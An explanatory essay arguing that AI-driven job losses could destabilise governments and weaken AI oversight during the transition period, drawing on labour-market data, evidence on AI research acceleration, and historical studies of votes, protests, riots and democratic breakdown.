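# How Economic and Political Instability During the AI Transition Could Raise Catastrophic Risk

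## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence may put many people out of work in the same years that governments have to judge how dangerous the most capable AI systems are. The argument is that this unemployment, besides hurting the people who lose their jobs, could disable the institutions that would otherwise prevent an AI catastrophe. A government that is putting down riots, has just fallen, or faces a public that no longer accepts its decisions will probably be worse at finding and stopping dangerous AI systems.

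A catastrophe here is harm on the scale of mass death, a permanent seizure of power, or lasting human loss of control over AI, and catastrophic risk is the chance of one. Oversight is what governments, outside evaluators and AI companies do to test AI systems, judge their danger, and restrict or stop them. The transition period is the years in which AI goes from helping with human work to doing most of it and societies have not yet adapted.

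People often raise the two parts of this concern separately. In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked for time to prepare for "social, political, and economic upheaval", as Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*. Gates's essay treats job losses and criminals using AI to design a disease as separate dangers. If the claim about oversight is right, job losses also make it harder to prevent such a disease.

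### Harm to workers and harm through failed oversight

Displacement is the loss of paid work, or of openings for new workers, because machines do the tasks. The welfare concern is that displacement harms the people it affects. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, cites evidence that displaced workers often struggle to move into new roles and suffer lasting damage to their psychological wellbeing, earnings and family life. This harm would be reason enough to act even if AI posed no catastrophic danger.

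Job displacement adds to catastrophic risk only through its effect on oversight. A hundred thousand unemployed law graduates who bring down a government may therefore add a lot to the risk, while ten million people who lose their jobs and live quietly on generous pensions add nothing.

So a policy can help with one concern without helping with the other. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists permanent inspectors inside AI companies as one option for monitoring them. Inspectors would let officials learn sooner that a model is dangerous, but they would not help a laid-off paralegal. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, includes unemployment insurance among the political responses to AI at work. If the government spent the money on that instead, the paralegal could pay the rent, but officials would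 know no more about what the model can do.

That accounting holds if unemployment doesn't affect oversight. If it does, the insurance may also provide some safety, because a laid-off paralegal who can pay the rent has less reason to want the government removed from power.

### What a risk factor is

Unemployment causes no AI catastrophe by itself, so it does not belong on a list of hazards next to engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord supplied a category for such conditions in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. An existential risk, for Ord, is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A risk factor, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) restate the idea in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, is a situation or event that may pose no such risk directly but can make an existential catastrophe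 more likely, or leave us less able to respond to one. (The catastrophes at issue here include some from which humanity would recover, so they form a wider class than Ord's.)

Ord took the idea of a risk factor from public health. Researchers there measure how much ill health is due to diseases such as cancer and heart disease. They also ask how much ill health would be avoided if nobody smoked, because smoking contributes to several diseases without being a disease itself.

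The size of a risk factor is likewise the total risk minus the risk that would remain if the factor disappeared. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the prospect of such a war might lower that risk by as much as a tenth, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. On these figures, great-power war could matter as much as all natural hazards combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

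Removing a condition that worsens many hazards can reduce risk more than eliminating any one of them. Suppose the world faces six separate hazards, and some condition raises each one's chance of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 3%. Eliminating one hazard would reduce the total risk by about three percentage points, while eliminating the condition would reduce it by about six.

Weak government looks like a condition of this sort. Many of the same officials and laws protect the public from AI-designed pathogens, AI-run cyberattacks, and misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend). Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include compromised political decision-making among their general risk factors, though the causes in their diagram are corporate lobbying and AI's effects on social media. They also call any ranking of factors by the number of hazards they affect "speculative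 at best", since a factor may affect many hazards only slightly.

### The chain from lost work to catastrophe

Calling instability a risk factor doesn't explain how it raises catastrophic risk. The proposed mechanism has five causal links, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

1. Displacement. AI takes over paid work, or closes entry-level openings, on a large scale. For this to happen, jobs have to disappear faster than displaced people and new graduates find other work, and within years rather than generations.
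2. Grievance and elite frustration. People who lose out blame someone they can act against, and some of them have the education, money or contacts to organise the rest. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a paper on replacing workers with AI, singles out as "especially destabilizing" a generation with degrees and no way into the sectors that promised advancement. The link fails if benefits and new careers absorb the anger, or if angry people withdraw from politics.
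3. Loss of legitimacy. Legitimacy is the public's belief that an authority has the right to decide, which makes people comply without force. The anger has to spread from particular leaders to the system that put them in office, so that voting them out no longer settles the matter. Protest then turns more easily into political violence, the collapse of governments or a breakdown of constitutional order.
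4. Weaker oversight. The upheaval has to reach the particular offices, budgets and laws on which AI oversight depends, or take up the attention of the people who run them. Companies, outside evaluators and other governments must also fail to make up the loss.
5. Catastrophe. Somebody must have an AI system capable of causing one, and working oversight must have been able to stop it. If oversight was useless to begin with, weakening it changes nothing.

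Mass unemployment does not produce this chain of events on its own. In Germany, unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million people in summer 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932, and the Weimar Republic fell in 1933. But *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) stresses that unemployment acted together with tight public finances, social conflict and an already vulnerable political order.

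Since every link has to hold, the probabilities multiply. The product of the first four is the chance that this route leads to weaker oversight. The fifth is the amount that weaker oversight adds to the risk of catastrophe, since some risk exists even under good oversight. Suppose, for illustration, that weaker oversight raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%.

| Chance that each of the first four links holds | Chance that all four hold | Catastrophic risk added (percentage points) |
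|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 41% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 24% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.3 |

If each link has a 70% chance, the route would still fail about three times in four, but it would add 1.2 percentage points, not far below Ord's figure for great-power war. If each link has a 50% chance, it would add less than a fifth of Ord's figure.

Each percentage in the table has to be the chance of a link *given that the earlier links already hold*. A collapse of legitimacy may be unlikely in an ordinary year but fairly likely after mass layoffs and two years of organised protest, so multiplying the ordinary-year figures would give too small an answer. The five-point rise is even less certain. Analysts in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) disagreed sharply about whether AI could escape human control and kill on a vast scale. Some thought it likely without adequate safeguards,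 while others found the idea vague and far-fetched.

Instability could also lower catastrophic risk. Barnett notes that job displacement could counteract public support for AI development, which would make restraint politically easier. In the 70% row, if upheaval strengthens oversight in the other 30% of cases at the fourth link and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 2%, the added risk falls from 1.2 points to 0.9. If the odds at that link are reversed, so that upheaval strengthens oversight 70% of the time, instability on balance lowers catastrophic risk by about 0.2 points. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether frightened and angry publics push their governments toward stronger or weaker oversight.

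A small product of probabilities would not mean that the overall risk from AI is low, because total risk also includes paths that bypass the chosen event. For example, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because states and companies no longer need their labour, does not require riots. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point about total risk in its accounting of probabilities.

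### Why timing matters

Weak oversight is most dangerous in the critical window, the part of the transition period when AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and safeguards are still unproven. Institutions have time to recover from upheaval that ends before the window opens, and upheaval that begins after safeguards are proven comes too late to do this kind of damage.

Some overlap seems likely, since an AI system that can do a programmer's or a biologist's job can also help write malware or design a pathogen. But overlap isn't guaranteed, because AI companies may automate their own research well before law firms and hospitals reorganise around the technology. The window would then open while unemployment was still low.

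Even a short overlap could matter, because some failures of oversight are permanent. Barnett considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, because a developer may be unable to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett also sees no reliable sign that would warn a government it was about to pass the point of no return. Whether getting through this period faster would help depends partly on whether the danger grows with each year spent in it (state risk) or comes from going through it at all (step risk).

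The most detailed evidence that the window may be near is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If AI speeds up AI research, there is less time to build and test safeguards.

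The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 once the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this material could help other developers. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Separately, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence in April that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated.

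*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply a roughly tenfold speedup in researchers' labour. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment. A model's capability depends on algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If those two inputs matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the earlier figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence,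 meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The calculation uses a very simple model and assumes the doubling; at METR's low end of 1.1 there would be little to extrapolate.

The window may be near but not yet open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

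Forecasters interpret the evidence very differently. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for this change. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already does very well, because a company can check whether a new training recipe works and profit from it without understanding why it works.

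Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted two researchers who disagreed about the dates. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10 to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, meaning a feedback loop in which AI rapidly improves AI. His median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, put the chance of an explosion above 50% and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. They disagreed about whether better AI can keep extracting large gains from a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil thought the evidence that it can was too weak to justify high confidence.

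The dates affect the first links of the chain. If Kokotajlo is right, the critical window could open before most employers have replaced any workers, and any upheaval early enough to matter would have to come from job losses already under way or from fear of future ones. If Erdil's median is right, displacement has more than a decade to spread through the economy, leaving more time for anger to build and for governments to respond.

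## From lost jobs to political upheaval

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, yet most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains why by treating production as a set of tasks. When machines take over some tasks, employers need less labour for the same output (the displacement effect). Two other effects increase demand for labour. Automation makes goods cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do (the productivity effect). New technology also creates new tasks, such as writing software and answering support calls about it, and people have the advantage in some of them (the reinstatement effect).

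For the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement lowered the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70% a year and the contribution of new tasks fell to 0.35%. Over three decades, the difference adds up to about a tenth of the demand for labour. Productivity also grew more slowly in the second period, so its growth offset less of the loss.

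New tasks save jobs only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. In the past people nearly always did, because a threshing machine could not learn new work such as repairing threshing machines. An AI system that could learn a new task as quickly as an employer could describe it would remove this protection. As long as people keep an advantage in enough of the new work, new tasks should continue to create jobs, but they may do so too slowly to help the people who lose theirs.

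### Why speed matters as well as the total

The people who lose the old jobs are often not the ones who get the new ones. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network, city by city. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), compared cities that switched early with cities that switched late. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were about as likely to have a job as before, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But ten years later, the operators who had lost their jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid work or not working at all.

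The number of people out of work at any one time is roughly the number who lose their jobs each month multiplied by the months each takes to find another. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a forecast by Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, that AI will displace up to 9% of American workers. Briggs has put that at about 15 million people over a decade, or an average of 125,000 a month. The table applies this calculation to those 15 million people, varying how quickly they lose their jobs and how quickly they find new ones.

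| Time over which 15 million people lose their jobs | Out of work at once if finding a job takes 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.4 million | 0.8 million | 1.5 million |
| Five years | 0.8 million | 1.5 million | 3.0 million |
| Two years | 1.9 million | 3.8 million | 7.5 million |

The smallest figure is about 0.2% of American payroll jobs and the largest is nearly 5%, on top of existing unemployment, even though the total number of lost jobs is the same in both cases. Losing jobs faster also makes finding new ones slower, because each search takes longer when many people are looking for work at the same time. A faster loss of jobs therefore moves the economy to the right in the table as well as down.

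The need to retrain slows the return to work further. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey Global Institute study (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential, and an office clerk can't get a nursing licence in three months. In an early sign of slow rehiring, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that finding a job takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over are affected most.

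Spreading the losses evenly over ten years is probably too optimistic. Briggs found in decades of data that firms mostly automate during downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good years but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a single two-year recession and took six months to find new ones, about 1.9 million of them would be out of work at once, when the recession had already increased the number of people competing for each opening.

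### How far displacement had gone by late 2026

American layoffs had not surged by late 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of payrolls, which is low by historical standards. New claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest on record. But hiring was also low, at 5.4 million people in September, a rate of 3.4%. Goldman's economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" job market.

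Companies blamed AI for a modest 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, by Goldman's count, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count covers only announced cuts, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include some cuts that had other causes, since investors may prefer to hear about AI than about weak sales. Announced cuts citing AI fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Over a similar period, Goldman estimates, employment in construction linked to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. AI may so far have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of it, though construction jobs end when the project is finished, and few people laid off from work such as graphic design become electricians.

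Lichtenberg reports that only a quarter of American business establishments used AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, though more than 60% did in computing and publishing. The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so the figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

The missing jobs show up more clearly in hiring. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, compared white-collar employment with its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by some 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the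 shortfall mostly to workers never being hired rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its recent average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

Payroll records show the same pattern by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no evidence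 of widespread job losses across the economy. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%.

The clearest case outside the United States is the call centre, long a common way into office work in poorer countries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other office employment but diverged from it after ChatGPT's release. Among former call-centre workers there who moved to other jobs, about one in nine went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales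 or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The evidence is mixed even here. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (J.C. Punongbayan, The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, an obvious candidate for collapse, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. That figure includes information technology and business services as well as call centres, so it does not contradict the global decline. Revelio Labs also found that the decline began in high-income countries, and companies there may still be sending work abroad while cutting it at home.

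### How much of it AI caused

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The 1.5 million estimate assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. But companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. Irwin and Brown note that the researchers who produced the estimate say both may have contributed. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of the deterioration in young workers' outcomes between April 2023 and December 2025 to a general decline in job openings. Demand for AI-related jobs accounted for a smaller but meaningful share, especially among new graduates. That variable measures what employers advertise for, which is only loosely related to the work AI has taken over.

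The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the decline. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year, so any decline that began earlier must have had another cause, at least at first.

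Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for exposure to interest rates and for remote work. It kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and absent where they mostly use it to work better. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They make no causal claim. AI probably explains a good part of the gap for young workers in exposed occupations, but it could account for most of the 1.5 million or very little of it.

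Economists also disagree about what comes next. Goldman expects the labour market to stay quiet for another year and AI to displace more workers after that. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, and Narayanan thinks people will do more checking and supervision as AI takes over the core of their jobs. Lichtenberg compares these views with a May 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within five years, and perhaps within one, AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs and unemployment could reach 10 to 20%. A year and a half later, there was little sign of this in the unemployment figures, though most of the five years remained.

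On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as organisers. The statement includes large-scale job displacement among the risks, and calls on economists, governments and technology leaders to start building institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI "may give us only a few years".

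Within days nearly 2,000 people had signed the statement, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The organisers got so many signatures by keeping the text short and vague. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to asking policymakers to act before they have any idea what they are doing, and said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. The statement says that AI *may* become far more powerful and *could* displace many workers, so it is good evidence that serious economists no longer dismiss the possibility, but not that mass displacement has begun.

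### Changed votes

Job displacement on the scale of late 2026 is too small, and too hard to see, to bring down a government. Past economic shocks are a guide to what a larger wave might do. People who lose work, or never get it, may vote differently, protest, turn to violence, or help to break the constitutional order, for example by backing a coup or a leader who dismantles the courts. In rich democracies, there is good evidence that economic shocks change votes, reasonable evidence that some shocks increase protest and rioting, and very little evidence that shocks by themselves break the constitutional order.

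*Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, is the best-known study of how import competition affects voting. Imports from China grew very fast after 2000. They hit American districts hard where local factories made the same goods, but had little effect on others. Comparing those districts directly would be misleading, since a district might import more because its factories were already failing. The study therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's own rise. Between 2000 and 2016, districts with more import competition moved towards Republicans in presidential elections and became more likely to elect a Republican to Congress. Majority-white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, majority-minority counties became more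 likely to elect liberal Democrats, and moderate Democrats became less likely to win in both.

In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same four economists calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Donald Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, and his combined margin was fewer than 80,000 votes, so any cause that moved one voter in a hundred could have decided the result. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen reached the same conclusion about the same three states in *Political Machinery* (2018), with industrial robots as the cause. Both calculations can be right. They show that a small shift in votes can change who governs, which is a weaker claim than saying that trade or robots turned a country against its institutions.

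*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), by Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Current occupation is a poor guide to who suffered from automation, because a former welder who now drives a delivery van would count as unaffected. The researchers instead used characteristics such as age and education to estimate which jobs each voter would probably have held before robots were introduced. To measure exposure, they combined these estimates with how easily robots could do those jobs and how quickly the country was installing them. People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for attitudes to immigration and cultural traditionalism. The difference between voters with average and high exposure was modest,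 at a few percentage points.

These shocks were not especially large. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The white-collar shortfall of 2026 is of the same order of magnitude. But Chinese imports closed factories in particular towns, and people there knew what had happened and whom to blame. A graduate who sends out two hundred applications and gets no reply cannot tell whether AI, interest rates or bad luck is responsible. So a similar number of missing jobs may produce less anger, at least until people settle on an explanation.

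Voting a government out is how a democracy is supposed to deal with angry people, so a change in votes is not in itself instability. A government that takes office after a bad year for jobs may also supervise AI companies more strictly than the last one did. The office workers and young people whom AI threatens differ from the factory workers in these studies, and may well choose different parties.

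### Protest

Unemployment does not reliably lead to protest. When the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, most families lost their income. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel lived among them and reported in *Marienthal* (1933) that the villagers became resigned. They walked more slowly, borrowed far fewer library books although they had all day to read, and dropped out of once-lively political clubs. Marienthal is therefore a case in which the second link in the argument about AI, from unemployment to political upheaval, did not hold.

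Financial crises have a much stronger record of producing protest. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers 20 advanced economies and more than 800 elections from 1870 to 2014. In the five years after a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. The far left made no comparable gain. Governing majorities shrank and parliaments split among more parties, which makes it harder to pass laws. Anti-government demonstrations almost tripled, riots roughly doubled, and general strikes became about a third more common.

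Ordinary recessions, even deep ones, had no such effect. The study suggests that voters blame a financial crisis on bankers and politicians and resent the rescue of those who caused it, whereas they see a normal recession as more or less nobody's fault. If so, the political reaction depends on whether people think someone caused their losses and profited from them. People could easily see job losses from AI that way, since a handful of companies would be earning the money and their executives announced the losses in advance. Nobody has tested this analogy, and no wave of automation in the period studied hit all the rich democracies at once.

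Most of the effects had also faded ten years after a crisis. That is reassuring for a country's welfare but less so for AI risk, because the critical period may last only a few years, and five years of weak coalitions and street protests could cover all of it.

### Violence

The best evidence that automation itself can cause violence comes from the Swing riots in the English countryside. Farm labourers there used to spend much of the winter beating grain out of its husks by hand. Threshing machines took that work away, and from the summer of 1830 labourers smashed machines, burned barns and threatened farmers in about 3,000 incidents. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farms and equipment to locate the machines, then matched the parishes with records of unrest. About 26% of parishes with machines had a riot, compared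 with about 14% of those without.

Conflict with labourers might have led farmers to buy threshing machines, rather than the other way round. To address this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil type. Heavy soils suit wheat, which made a threshing machine worth buying, and they had no obvious connection with the temper of the labourers. Parishes whose soil favoured the machines had more riots, so the machines were probably a cause. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work, and stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families relied. This fits the view that displacement causes more unrest when displaced workers have less chance of being rehired.

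The rioters destroyed a great deal of property but killed almost nobody. Labourers in 1830 had no vote, no union to bargain for them and no unemployment insurance, though the parish gave the poor some relief. The study is therefore better evidence of what people do when they have no other recourse than of what laid-off accountants would do in a country with elections. The nearest modern evidence is that riots double after financial crises, from a low starting point.

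Larger-scale violence seems to require more than an economic shock. In *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman studied developing countries that export commodities such as coffee, copper or oil. These countries usually can't control world prices, so price swings serve as natural experiments on their income. Between 1957 and 2007, falling prices did not make new civil wars or other new conflicts more likely, even when the fall was large and the country was already at high risk. Prices did matter a little once a war had begun, since rising prices went with shorter and less deadly wars.

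That result weakens the case that hardship leads to fighting simply by making people angry. Many people always have grievances, but starting an armed movement also takes leaders, money, weapons and a weak opponent. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas, supports this distinction between having grievances and being able to fight over them. When coffee prices fell in Colombia, violence rose in the coffee-growing districts because lower wages made it cheaper to recruit fighters. Colombia was already at war, so there were armed groups to recruit them.

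Bazzi and Blattman's finding applies only imperfectly to AI. A fall in the price of copper is often temporary, so miners can hope for a recovery, but a clerk replaced by software can't expect the job back. Their data also don't cover demonstrations or votes, which are much more common than war. Even so, if large income shocks rarely start wars in poor countries with weak armies, job losses would be unlikely to start one in Canada.

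### Breakdown of the constitutional order

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, tried to predict breakdowns directly. Jack Goldstone and colleagues describe its model in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010). They compiled cases of civil war, genocide and democratic collapse around the world between 1955 and 2003, and compared each country where one began with countries that were stable in the same year. They tested many economic, social and political measures and kept four: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. With these, the model could distinguish unstable countries from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy.

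The type of regime accounted for most of the model's predictive power. Full democracies and full dictatorships were both fairly stable. Regimes in between were less so, above all partial democracies with factionalism, where elections are real but the parties represent hostile groups that each try to take everything when they win. The odds of instability in these partial democracies were more than 30 times those in a full dictatorship. Measures such as economic growth or inflation added little predictive power once the model included the four factors.

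At face value, this is evidence against the claim that lost jobs lead to breakdown. It implies that a consolidated democracy with 12% unemployment would be in far less danger than a divided half-democracy with 4%. But there are three reasons for caution. First, infant mortality is largely a measure of poverty, so the model does include long-run economic conditions. Second, economic trouble may also work slowly, by turning a full democracy into a factional one, and the result would then appear in the model as an effect of regime type. Third, Goldstone and colleagues compared countries within the same year, so their method would barely detect a shock that hits every country at once, as AI could.

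Wealth also seems to protect democracies. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per head was $6,055 in 1985 prices. Today's rich democracies are several times richer than that. The collapses of the 1930s, including Germany's, happened in much poorer countries, many of them new to democracy. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke examined 171 elections from that period. They found that the extreme right gained where the slump dragged on, but little from a single bad year, and that its gains were largest in countries with a short history of democracy. A long wait for new jobs would therefore be more dangerous than a sharp but brief rise in unemployment.

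A country's category can change. Barbara Walter, a political scientist who served on the Task Force, points out in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022) that the Polity project, which scores regimes from −10 to +10, lowered the United States to +5 around the end of 2020, just below the usual threshold of +6 for a democracy. The score went back up within a year, and one project's rating is weak evidence for a forecast, but the Task Force took its regime types from the same ratings. If those ratings are roughly right, a given number of lost jobs is more dangerous in a country that is already bitterly divided.

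Since 1990 the more common threat to middle-income and richer democracies has come from leaders who win elections and then weaken the courts, the press and the electoral rules. A shift in votes can therefore lead to democratic breakdown without any violence. Hungary needed an international bailout in 2008, and its unemployment rate was above 10% when it voted in April 2010. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to replace the constitution without other parties' votes, which it did within a year. The economy was only part of the reason Fidesz won. The Socialist government had also been deeply unpopular since 2006, when a recording leaked in which its prime minister admitted lying about the state of the country.

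## Too many educated people for too few elite positions

Fidesz began in 1988 as a few dozen students and recent graduates who met at a residential college for law students in Budapest. Hungary's communist rulers were training such people for good jobs but would not share power with them. The founders were a small counter-elite, a group of educated or wealthy people who are shut out of power and organise against those who hold it. The argument that AI could cause instability relies on such groups, because someone has to turn the anger of people who lose work into a party, a programme or a plot.

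Elite overproduction occurs when more people seek positions of power and status than there are positions available. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, popularized the term. Interviewed in *Are we overproducing elites and instability?* (Grossmann, 2023), he compares it to a game of musical chairs in which more and more players join but the number of chairs stays the same. AI could create the same surplus by reducing the number of junior posts in law, consulting, government and the media while universities turn out as many graduates as before.

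### From Huntington to Turchin

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the argument its modern form in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). A country that modernises quickly can educate people faster than its economy creates the jobs they expect. The political scientist Yascha Mounk retells Huntington's example of South Korea in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*. Literacy there rose from 22% in 1945 to 88% in 1970, and in 1960 the country's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. That April, a rigged election set off student protests that forced President Syngman Rhee to resign, and a year later army officers seized power. Because the election set off the protests, jobs were not the only grievance.

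Huntington thought that alienated people were more dangerous the more schooling they had. He argued that university graduates prepare revolutions, people from technical and secondary schools plan coups, and those who left after primary school cause more frequent but less significant unrest.

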